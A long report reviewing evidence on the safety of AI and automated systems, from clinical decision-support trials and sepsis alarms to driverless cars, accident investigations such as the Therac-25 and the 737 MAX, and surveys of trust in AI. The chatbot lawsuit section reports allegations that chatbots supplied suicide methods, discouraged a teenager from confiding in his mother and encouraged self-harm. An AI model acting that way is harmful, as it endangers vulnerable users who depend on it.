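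Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two about deaths. In one case, the tool produced several red warnings in the background for a young adult with chest pain, but the clinician didn't have access to the tool, and the patient died after the visit. In the other, an infant with low oxygen died after seeing a clinician who did have access. The tool had produced red warnings recommending oxygen, but the software did not display warnings reliably in those early weeks, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Korom and colleagues found no report in which the tool's advice had caused harm, but such a case would appear in the reports only if someone at Penda had noticed and recorded it.

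A second study followed patients more closely. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. They telephoned the officers' patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. They counted a treatment as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Only about 1% of the patients were lost to follow-up.

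Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the AI tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group. The direction probably changed because the two groups drew their patients from different mixes of clinics. One clinic contributed 90 patients to the AI group and 585 to the other, while another contributed 1,088 and 401. Neither result is distinguishable from chance. The trial is consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one more.

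Family doctors who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the clinician had used the tool. One reason this didn't lead to clearly better health may be that most patients recover whatever the clinician does. Another is that clinicians often didn't use good advice. The doctors also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 918 mostly or entirely safe and appropriate and 42 to some degree unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed 195 of the 1,000 warnings fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all, and the doctors thought 716 of these decisions were unjustified. Underuse was a bigger problem here than overreliance, the reverse of what happened in most of the experiments with deliberately wrong advice.

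Agweyu and colleagues describe the tool as safe in the trial's abstract, but say later in the paper that the trial could not detect rare severe harms. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the tool. By the rule of three, if no such harm occurred among 4,693 patients, the upper bound on its rate is about 1 in 1,600, which would mean up to 250 serious harms a year across Penda's roughly 400,000 visits. Simulations suggested that measuring a modest difference in deaths and admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, and the organisers decided not to extend the trial.

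Nurses have less evidence of this kind. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 reports, looking for evaluations of AI that carries out several steps towards a goal and adjusts as it goes. Thirteen reports met the review's definition, and only two of those had tested nurses and AI together in live care. None of the 28 examined what happens to a patient after the AI makes an error, including who is responsible for the error or corrects it.

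### Epic's sepsis model

Trials like these are rare, and hospitals often install prediction software without one. Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, supplied them with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model closely resembles the ward alarm. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an *external validation* of it, based on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. In an external validation, independent researchers test a model on patients whose data the developer did not use.

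Wong and colleagues measured how often Epic's sepsis model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who didn't. Guessing would achieve this half the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but Wong and colleagues found 63%. At the alert threshold they studied, the model would have flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of the total, and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Clinicians had promptly given antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients it caught, so staff would have had to answer about 38 alerts for each patient who might have benefited. Epic objected that the analysis left out the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on.

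A later Michigan study by Fahad Kamran and colleagues, published in 2024, suggests why the model had looked better to its makers. The model scored well when the researchers included predictions from a patient's whole stay, but it did about as well as chance when they counted only predictions made before doctors had begun to act on their suspicions. Much of its apparent skill seems to have come from clues that doctors leave in the record, such as an order for a blood test. An alarm that learns to track nurses' worries has the same flaw, because it is least useful when nobody is worried about the patient.

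Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. The Michigan figures describe the old version and can't be applied to the new one. They also describe only the software's performance, since Wong and colleagues did not measure whether patients died because of missed alerts or whether nurses started to rely on the absence of an alert.

Another sepsis system has a more favourable record. In 2022 Roy Adams and colleagues reported on software that had monitored about 590,000 patients at five American hospitals. Among patients with sepsis whom it flagged before treatment, those whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours were about 19% less likely to die than the others, after adjustment for how ill they were. But the study did not assign patients to a fast or slow response. A clinician may respond quickly because the ward is quiet or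 the signs are obvious, and either could improve a patient's chances regardless of the software. Suchi Saria, who led the research, founded the company that sells the system.

### Colonoscopy after months with AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark possible adenomas on the screen, and randomised trials show that doctors find adenomas in more patients while the software is on. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial with 685 patients, in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. Neither trial followed patients to see whether fewer developed cancer.

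In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on how doctors who had become used to AI software performed without it. Four Polish centres had introduced the software in late 2021. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they were not beginners who had never acquired the skill.

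The drop of six percentage points is large and is the most direct evidence so far of deskilling from medical AI. It doesn't prove that AI was the cause, because the study compares two periods rather than randomly assigned groups. The doctors did more colonoscopies in the second period and may have been more tired or hurried, and the patients may have differed too. In the second period, doctors who used AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% they had found unaided in the first period. If the software helped as much as it did in the trials, something besides lost skill probably lowered the detection rates. A better test would randomly assign some doctors to months of AI use and others to none, then have all of them work without it.

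Penda's clinicians appeared to improve when using AI Consult, while the Polish doctors appeared to get worse with their colonoscopy software. Both findings could be right, because the tools worked differently. AI Consult criticised what the clinician had already written, whereas the colonoscopy software marked growths while the doctor was still looking. A tool may preserve more of people's skill if it lets them make their own judgement first, but no trial has compared the two designs directly.

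### Recalls and incident reports

Companies usually get permission to sell an AI-enabled medical device in the United States by showing that it is similar enough to one already on the market, often without a trial on patients. Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues examined 950 such devices in 2025 and found that 60 of them accounted for 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common reason. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were more common among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation. This fits the argument for testing first, but makers who skip validation may also be careless in other ways.

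A recall shows that somebody found a fault, but not that the fault hurt anyone, since many recalls involve only a software update. The absence of a recall may mean that nobody was looking for faults. The study also had no data on how often hospitals used each device, so its results don't show which devices were the most dangerous per patient.

Reports of individual incidents are even harder to interpret. Boris Babic and colleagues searched American reports from 2010 to 2023 for 823 AI-enabled devices and found 943, over 98% of which concerned fewer than five devices. It is hard to believe that almost all the others worked for years without a serious fault. Staff can see when a machine is broken, so they report it. But if a ward alarm stays silent while a patient bleeds after an operation, her death looks like a result of the surgery, and the nurse has no obvious reason to report the software.

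### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo, which runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, must report its crashes to the US government. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* comparing Waymo's crashes with police records of crashes by human drivers in the same areas, on the same kinds of road. The study covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025.

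Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. They had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, though few had occurred and the plausible range was 39% to 99%. Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 types of crash studied.

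All the researchers worked for Waymo. Outsiders can check the crash reports, but the human benchmark depends on judgments that are harder to verify. People don't report many minor crashes to the police, so the researchers had to estimate how many were missing, and too high an estimate would make Waymo look safer by comparison. The benchmark also includes the drunk drivers and old cars that Koopman and Widen warn about. A 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly addresses the problem of old cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent models with modern safety equipment. Nobody has yet compared Waymo with sober, attentive drivers in new cars.

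Even so, these objections cannot easily explain such large differences in injury crashes. The findings apply to the city streets where Waymo was operating, not to motorways, snow or cities it had yet to enter.

Waymo has driven too few miles to support a similar claim about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have an average of about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, and a better than even chance of having none. A record of no deaths over that distance would therefore have been almost no evidence that Waymo was safer. By September 2025 Waymo had counted 127 million miles, less than half of the 275 million without a death that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires. Passing that total would not settle the question, because the software has changed along the way and people disagree about which deaths to count. In January 2025, for instance, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped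 cars that included an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car.

Injury statistics can also miss a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses while children might have been crossing. The low injury rate did not reveal this fault. It was discovered because people reported the cars and the national road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation.

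### Cars whose drivers must be ready to take over

Tesla's Autopilot and similar systems steer the car and control its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when the system fails. Their safety record therefore reflects the system and the driver together, and depends in large part on the driver's attention.

Tesla publishes figures in which its cars travel several times further between crashes with Autopilot on than the average American car does. This comparison is almost worthless as evidence about Autopilot, because people have mostly used it on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and in cars that are newer than average. Drivers also tend to switch such systems off, or take over from them, when the road becomes difficult, so the hardest miles are counted as human driving.

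Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report serious crashes in which driver assistance was in use. These reports can't be used to rank makes of car by safety, because they don't include how far each make has driven. They also make companies that know less about their crashes look safer, because a car that transmits data after every crash will produce more reports than one whose maker learns of a crash only if somebody complains.

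Investigations reveal more about how drivers fail to supervise these systems. In April 2024 NHTSA finished a study of Tesla crashes that it had begun in 2021. It identified 211 crashes in which the front of a car using Autopilot hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard. Thirteen of those crashes killed people. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough detail to estimate how long the hazard had been visible, it was visible for five seconds or more, which is ample time for an attentive driver to react. Tesla had recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to strengthen their warnings to inattentive drivers, but NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the change was adequate, partly because crashes had continued after it.

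The agency has also been investigating Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In October 2024 it began to examine crashes in fog, glare and dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million cars after reports that cars using the system had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. Opening an investigation doesn't mean the agency has found a defect, and a list of crashes doesn't show whether drivers would have had more or fewer without the system.

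The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, compared the crash and insurance records of similar cars with and without partial automation. In 2024 it reported no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Automatic emergency braking, by contrast, cut crashes into the vehicle ahead by about half in the institute's studies. With emergency braking, the driver still controls the car and the system intervenes only at the last moment, as the F-16's ground-collision system does, so the driver has little reason to stop paying attention.

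## Accident investigations and deaths that reached the courts

Crash records show how often people die, but seldom why the people who might have stopped a failure didn't. Accident investigators reconstruct what the machine did before a single death and what the people around it could see, sometimes to a fraction of a second. Four such reconstructions concern a radiotherapy machine, an air-defence missile, a self-driving test car and an airliner, of which only the car relied on machine learning.

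### The Therac-25 overdoses, 1985 to 1987

The Therac-25 treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, with a target and a filter between the beam and the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. The earlier Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical locks to guard against errors in this setup. AECL, the Canadian state company that designed the Therac-25, left out many of these protections and relied on software. The Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six people, three of whom died as a result.

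Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, describe a radiation overdose at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. An experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and because of a programming error it checked for changes only early in that period. The screen and the turntable switched to electrons, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The patient, a man who should have received 180 rads (a unit of radiation dose), probably received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second.

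The operator saw the message "Malfunction 54" and a reading that suggested the patient had received far too little radiation. The clinic's documents didn't explain what the message meant for him. The machine classed the fault as minor, so she could continue by pressing one key, as she had often done before. She pressed it, and the beam struck him again as he was getting up to find help. She couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died five months later.

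AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, and one reportedly said an overdose was impossible. The clinic had the machine checked for electrical problems and began using it again. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks. The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her to repeat her keystrokes until the message reappeared. The fault depended on fast editing, so skilled operators were more likely to trigger it. AECL could reproduce it only after Hager explained how fast the operator had to type.

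AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion and gave no justification. The clinic had treated more than 500 patients before the first accident, but that was too few to show that the machine was safe. By the rule of three, it supports an upper bound on the accident rate of only about 1 in 170 patients.

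After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it never confirmed the cause. It redesigned the switch system and claimed that this had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns that winter, the hospital did not believe the machine had malfunctioned, partly because of that claim. In January 1987, a different programming error caused a fatal overdose in another Yakima patient.

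The Therac-20 contained the same software error that killed the patients in Tyler. At the University of Chicago, students learning to use one kept blowing its fuses because they edited the settings in unusual ways. Separate safety circuits stopped the beam from turning on, so nobody was hurt. The machine in Tyler had no such backup, so this is close to a controlled comparison.

Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so there is only partial information about how AECL developed and managed the software. She and Turner relied on lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

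### The Patriot shootings, 2003

A Patriot battery uses radar to track aircraft and missiles. Its computers show their conclusions to the crew as icons on a screen, and it identifies friendly aircraft by exchanging coded signals with them, according to MIT Technology Review. Fox News reported that Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles during the invasion of Iraq. They also shot down two allied jets, a British Tornado and an American Hornet, killing three airmen. A Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

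Britain's Ministry of Defence published its account of the Tornado's loss in 2004. The aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait when the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the coded signal, was probably not working. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew had little information from other units. They believed a missile was heading for them, had about a minute to decide, and fired. The British investigators concluded that the classification rules were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had.

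US Central Command blamed the transponder and said that the Patriot crew had followed procedures, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* mentions an unofficial explanation, that the Patriot misidentified the aircraft. These explanations can both be true, because the broken transponder became fatal when the computer misread the Tornado's flight path and the crew had no other information to check that reading against.

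In a 2005 report on the shootings, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that troops should have had a greater role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. It also criticised the identification systems and the lack of a way to combine data from different sensors. But the crews may not have been ready for a greater role. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

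Earlier testing had found the identification problem. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the task force, which called the problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it properly.

The task force also pointed out how many friendly aircraft were in the sky. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If, hypothetically, Patriots mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, they would make about four such mistakes. With only nine real missiles, almost a third of the missile icons would represent friendly aircraft. It can therefore be dangerous to act on a classifier's output even when it is right about friendly aircraft 99.99% of the time, and the crew could not tell this from their screen.

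### The Uber test car, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, examined the car's data and a video of the operator. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) supports the following sequence:

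| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
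| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; holds off braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

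Whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to, so in an emergency the software waited one second, without alerting the operator, in case the hazard disappeared or the operator reacted. After that, it braked hard only if doing so could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise the car slowed gently, although harder braking might have made the impact less severe.

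The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but they suggest that switching off its system removed a lot of protection.

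The operator had been streaming a television show, and she had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The company could review video of its operators but rarely did. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019), and its self-driving unit had no formal safety plan.

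The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

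### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the active sensor's reading was about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain brought it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. He countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who countered it less effectively. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

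The Indonesian investigation, published in 2019, found that the pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS. An alert meant to show that the two sensors disagreed wasn't working, because Boeing's software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional display. The previous night, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely by cutting power to the motor that MCAS used. They left that and other important details out of their written report, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew understood the problem.

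The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 knew more, because Boeing and regulators had told airlines about the danger after the first crash. In March 2019 they too cut the power to the motor. They then had to turn a trim wheel by hand to adjust the tail and bring the nose up, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the wheel. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

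Boeing's assessment had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. Its engineers had tested pilots and machine together, as a joint-system assessment should, but only with an unexpected push from MCAS. They had not tested a failed sensor, which would also make the control column shake and set off several conflicting warnings, making it harder for pilots to respond. A congressional inquiry later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012.

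In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived regulators about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of them, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

### What machine learning contributed

None of the other three machines learned from data. The Therac-25 and MCAS ran conventional programs, and the Patriot sorted targets by rules that people had written. Even so, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, lists a news story about the Tornado, The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), under two AI incidents.

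Machine learning probably contributed to the Uber crash by making the car's perception unstable. A system that learns from examples can classify the same woman as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object within five seconds, and engineers can't find every failure like this by reading the code. But engineers decided that the car should discard her earlier positions, delay its braking and operate without the Volvo's backup. A reviewer could have questioned each decision without understanding how the classifier worked.

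In all four cases, the designers relied on a person to catch the machine's errors without establishing that the person could do it. The Therac-25 operator saw a falsely reassuring dose reading, and the Patriot crew had a minute to respond and a misleading icon on their display. The Uber operator got an alert a fifth of a second before impact, and the Lion Air pilots had never read about the program they were trying to counteract. Assessing what the person would see and how long they would have to respond could have exposed all these weaknesses, whether or not the system used AI.

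### Hindsight and the last person in the chain

Knowing how a case ended changes how people judge it. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues asked anaesthetists to review cases that were identical except that the injury was temporary in one version and permanent in the other. The share who considered the care appropriate was about 30 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. Someone reading about the Uber crash already knows that a woman is about to appear in the dark, and may find it hard to imagine the 19 uneventful minutes of driving before that.

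One safeguard against hindsight is to look for warnings written before the accident. In September 1985 a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended fitting the Therac-25 with an independent check on the turntable's position. That November the Canadian regulator asked AECL to make certain dose faults stop the treatment, so that operators could no longer continue by pressing a key. AECL reduced the number of retries allowed from five to three and installed no independent check. In the fatal Yakima accident in January 1987, the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position. Boeing's simulator result and the Patriot's known identification problems also predate the deaths in those cases.

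This safeguard is imperfect because any large project produces warnings that no disaster follows, and investigators read mainly the ones that preceded a disaster. It works best when the warning was specific and the remedy was cheap, as with the turntable.

In hindsight, it is especially easy to blame whoever touched the controls last, because their mistake is closest to the death and easiest to imagine undoing. Leveson and Turner object that almost every cause of an accident, including a designer's omission, is someone's error, so "human error" explains very little. A better question is whether another competent person in the same position would have done the same. Many would have in the Tyler case, where pressing the key was routine. Operators at one clinic saw about 40 dose-rate faults on some days, and the Tyler operator had been told in training that the machine's many safety mechanisms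 made an overdose virtually impossible.

The answer is less clear for the Uber operator. She bears some responsibility for Herzberg's death because she was watching television while supervising a test car. But the NTSB described long periods of distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, so Uber should have expected some operators to stop watching the road. Replacing her would have protected the public only until another operator stopped paying attention. Keeping an independent braking system would have given some protection whoever was at the wheel.

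Excusing operators automatically would also be wrong. The crew that flew the Lion Air plane the night before it crashed dealt with the same fault. American and French investigators complained that Ethiopia's final report did not adequately cover the performance of Flight 302's crew, who had left the engines at take-off power. Better training might have saved that flight, but Boeing's redesign helps even a badly trained crew, because MCAS now compares both sensors and is limited in how often it can act.

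### A survey of fatal incidents

Most deaths involving automated systems never receive an investigation as thorough as these. In *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three public databases for fatal or nearly fatal incidents in 2025: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository, and a monitor run by the OECD. He used search terms such as "death", "kill" and "suicide", then sorted the results into five categories.

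| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Robots | Self-driving cars, industrial and surgical robots, armed drones |
| Essential services | A ranking of patients waiting for liver transplants; software that set staffing in a care home |
| Hazardous guidance | Fatal navigation directions; a mushroom guide, apparently written by AI, that reportedly put a family in hospital |
| Algorithmic recommendations | Social media posts alleged to have influenced suicides and fatal accidents |
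| Conversational agents | Chatbots acting as companions that encouraged violence or self-harm |

Robots were by far the largest category, with over 50 incidents, but many of the robots had no AI in control. Industrial robots usually follow fixed programs, and surgeons operate surgical robots remotely. Well over 30 of the incidents were crashes of self-driving or partly self-driving cars. Most of these crashes involved Teslas, and it was often unclear whether Autopilot had been on. About 15 incidents involved military technology, and in almost all of those a person had decided to attack.

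The survey shows how varied the routes to harm are. A search limited to machines that move would miss a patient whom an algorithm placed too low on a transplant list. But Tuovinen sorted the incidents alone and calls his findings tentative. One database accepts submissions from the public, and the OECD's monitor uses AI to classify news articles, so a strange death involving a famous company is much more likely to appear than a death on a hospital ward that drew little attention. As with reports of medical device faults and car crashes, nobody can turn the counts into rates.

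### Injuries during AI-assisted surgery

The same difficulty arises in reports about TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its maker, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added AI to the software. In February 2026 Reuters reported that the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and other adverse events afterwards. At least ten people were reported injured between late 2021 and November 2025. One surgeon allegedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

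Both stroke patients sued in Texas. They allege that TruDi misled their surgeons about where the instruments were, and one also argues that the product was safer before it contained AI. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the business in 2024, told Reuters there was no credible evidence connecting the system or its AI to the injuries. The company said the reports showed only that TruDi had been in use when something went wrong.

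The company is right that a report to the FDA does not establish a cause. Reports might have increased because surgeons used the system more often, or because the word "AI" made them more likely to report problems. Still, an increase from eight reports to at least 100 is too large to ignore. To find out whether the AI was responsible, investigators would need the number of operations before and after the change, and recordings of both the position the software gave for each instrument and its actual position. Even if the software was wrong, they would have to ask whether the surgeon had any other way of knowing, as they would for a pilot or a radiotherapy operator.

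### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional roles. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she alleged that the company had knowingly designed an app that drew children into dependent and sexualised relationships, and that it had failed to act when her son wrote about suicide.

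The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on the ground that the US constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to continue and declined, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech. A judge deciding such a request assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling did not determine whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death. Court filings in January 2026 showed that the parties, together with families in other states, had agreed to settle without publishing the terms. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because it wants to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so the settlement doesn't establish what caused his death either.

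Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to draft a suicide note. It also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that OpenAI did not end the conversations or alert anyone.

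In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility. It said that Adam had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had evaded its safeguards in breach of the terms of use. These claims don't necessarily contradict the family's, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a crisis line and still give dangerous answers in between. OpenAI had already acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, without admitting that this contributed to Adam's death. By early 2026, no court had decided whether ChatGPT caused his death.

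In November 2025, plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI, four of them over suicides. In December, the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid delusions about her. The claims in these lawsuits were also unproven when filed.

A trial could produce only a limited finding. In an American civil case, a jury decides whether something was more likely than not a substantial cause of one person's death, and that person's illness, family, school and earlier history may all have played a part. The conversation logs can show what the chatbot wrote, but not what the person would have done if it had written something else or if they had never used it.

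Lawsuits also can't show whether chatbots increase suicide overall. In October 2025 OpenAI said ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users and estimated that 0.15% of them had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. That is about 1.2 million people. At the worldwide suicide rate of around 9 per 100,000 people a year, about 72,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide every year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some of them would have discussed their plans with it.

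If ChatGPT raised or lowered that number by 1%, there would be 720 more or fewer deaths a year. Most of the additional deaths would probably never reach a court, and none of the prevented deaths would appear in a lawsuit or an incident database, so a handful of cases is compatible with either effect. To tell which is happening, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not use a chatbot, or who used versions with different safeguards.

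A developer doesn't need to wait for that research before correcting a fault found in its logs. If the Raines' figure of 377 flagged messages is accurate, OpenAI's software repeatedly detected that a boy was in danger, but the product had no effective way to respond.

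## Surveys of who trusts AI with their safety

The families in those lawsuits are a tiny fraction of the people whose relatives have asked a chatbot about their health. Surveys can estimate how many people ask, how much they trust the answers and why they use a chatbot. The results depend heavily on which kind of AI and which sense of trust a question is about.

### Trust in 47 countries

The largest recent survey comes from the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which helped to fund it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the responses of 48,340 people in 47 countries, surveyed online between November 2024 and January 2025. Each person read about one of four kinds of AI, chosen at random, and said how willing they were to trust it. Overall, 46% were willing, with 52% for AI in healthcare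 and between 42% and 45% for AI in hiring, generative AI, and AI in general.

The people asked about healthcare had read that the AI was used "to improve the diagnosis of disease" and that doctors used it to inform their decisions, so the 52% were willing to trust a tool that a doctor would check. Some of them might not trust a chatbot that told them their chest pain was harmless. Gillespie and colleagues also define trust to include willingness to share personal data, so a person who thinks a system is accurate but worries about privacy may appear distrustful.

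Willingness to trust AI ranged from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria, and averaged 39% in advanced economies and 57% in emerging ones. Differences in the quality of AI can't easily explain the gap, because people in many countries use the same chatbots. Some of the gap may be reasonable, since a mediocre tool is more useful where doctors are scarce. Some may come from the sample, because the survey was online and missed people who are offline. Half of the respondents had also been to university, and this group reported more trust.

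In the 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed in 2022, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43% in two years, and the share who were worried about it rose from 49% to 62%. Yet the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67% over the same period. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that experience has taught people what AI gets wrong. That is plausible, but they surveyed different people each time and can't separate the effect of experience from that of news coverage. Two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, though presumably most of them were not doing work in which an error could kill.

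### Americans who ask AI about their health

KFF, a non-profit that studies American health policy, finds respondents by drawing addresses and telephone numbers at random, so its polls depend less on who volunteers for online panels. It surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 (KFF, 2026). In the previous year, 32% had asked an AI tool about their physical or mental health, compared with 80% who had asked a health professional and 68% who had used a search engine.

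In one poll, 69% of adults who had used AI for physical health trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. These figures imply that about a third of all adults trust it that much. People may come to trust AI by using it, but people who already trust it are also more likely to try it, and a single poll can't separate the two effects.

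About one user in five said a major reason for asking AI was that they couldn't afford a doctor. A similar share, and 38% of users under 30, said a major reason was that they had no regular doctor or couldn't get an appointment. These users may rely on a chatbot without trusting it much.

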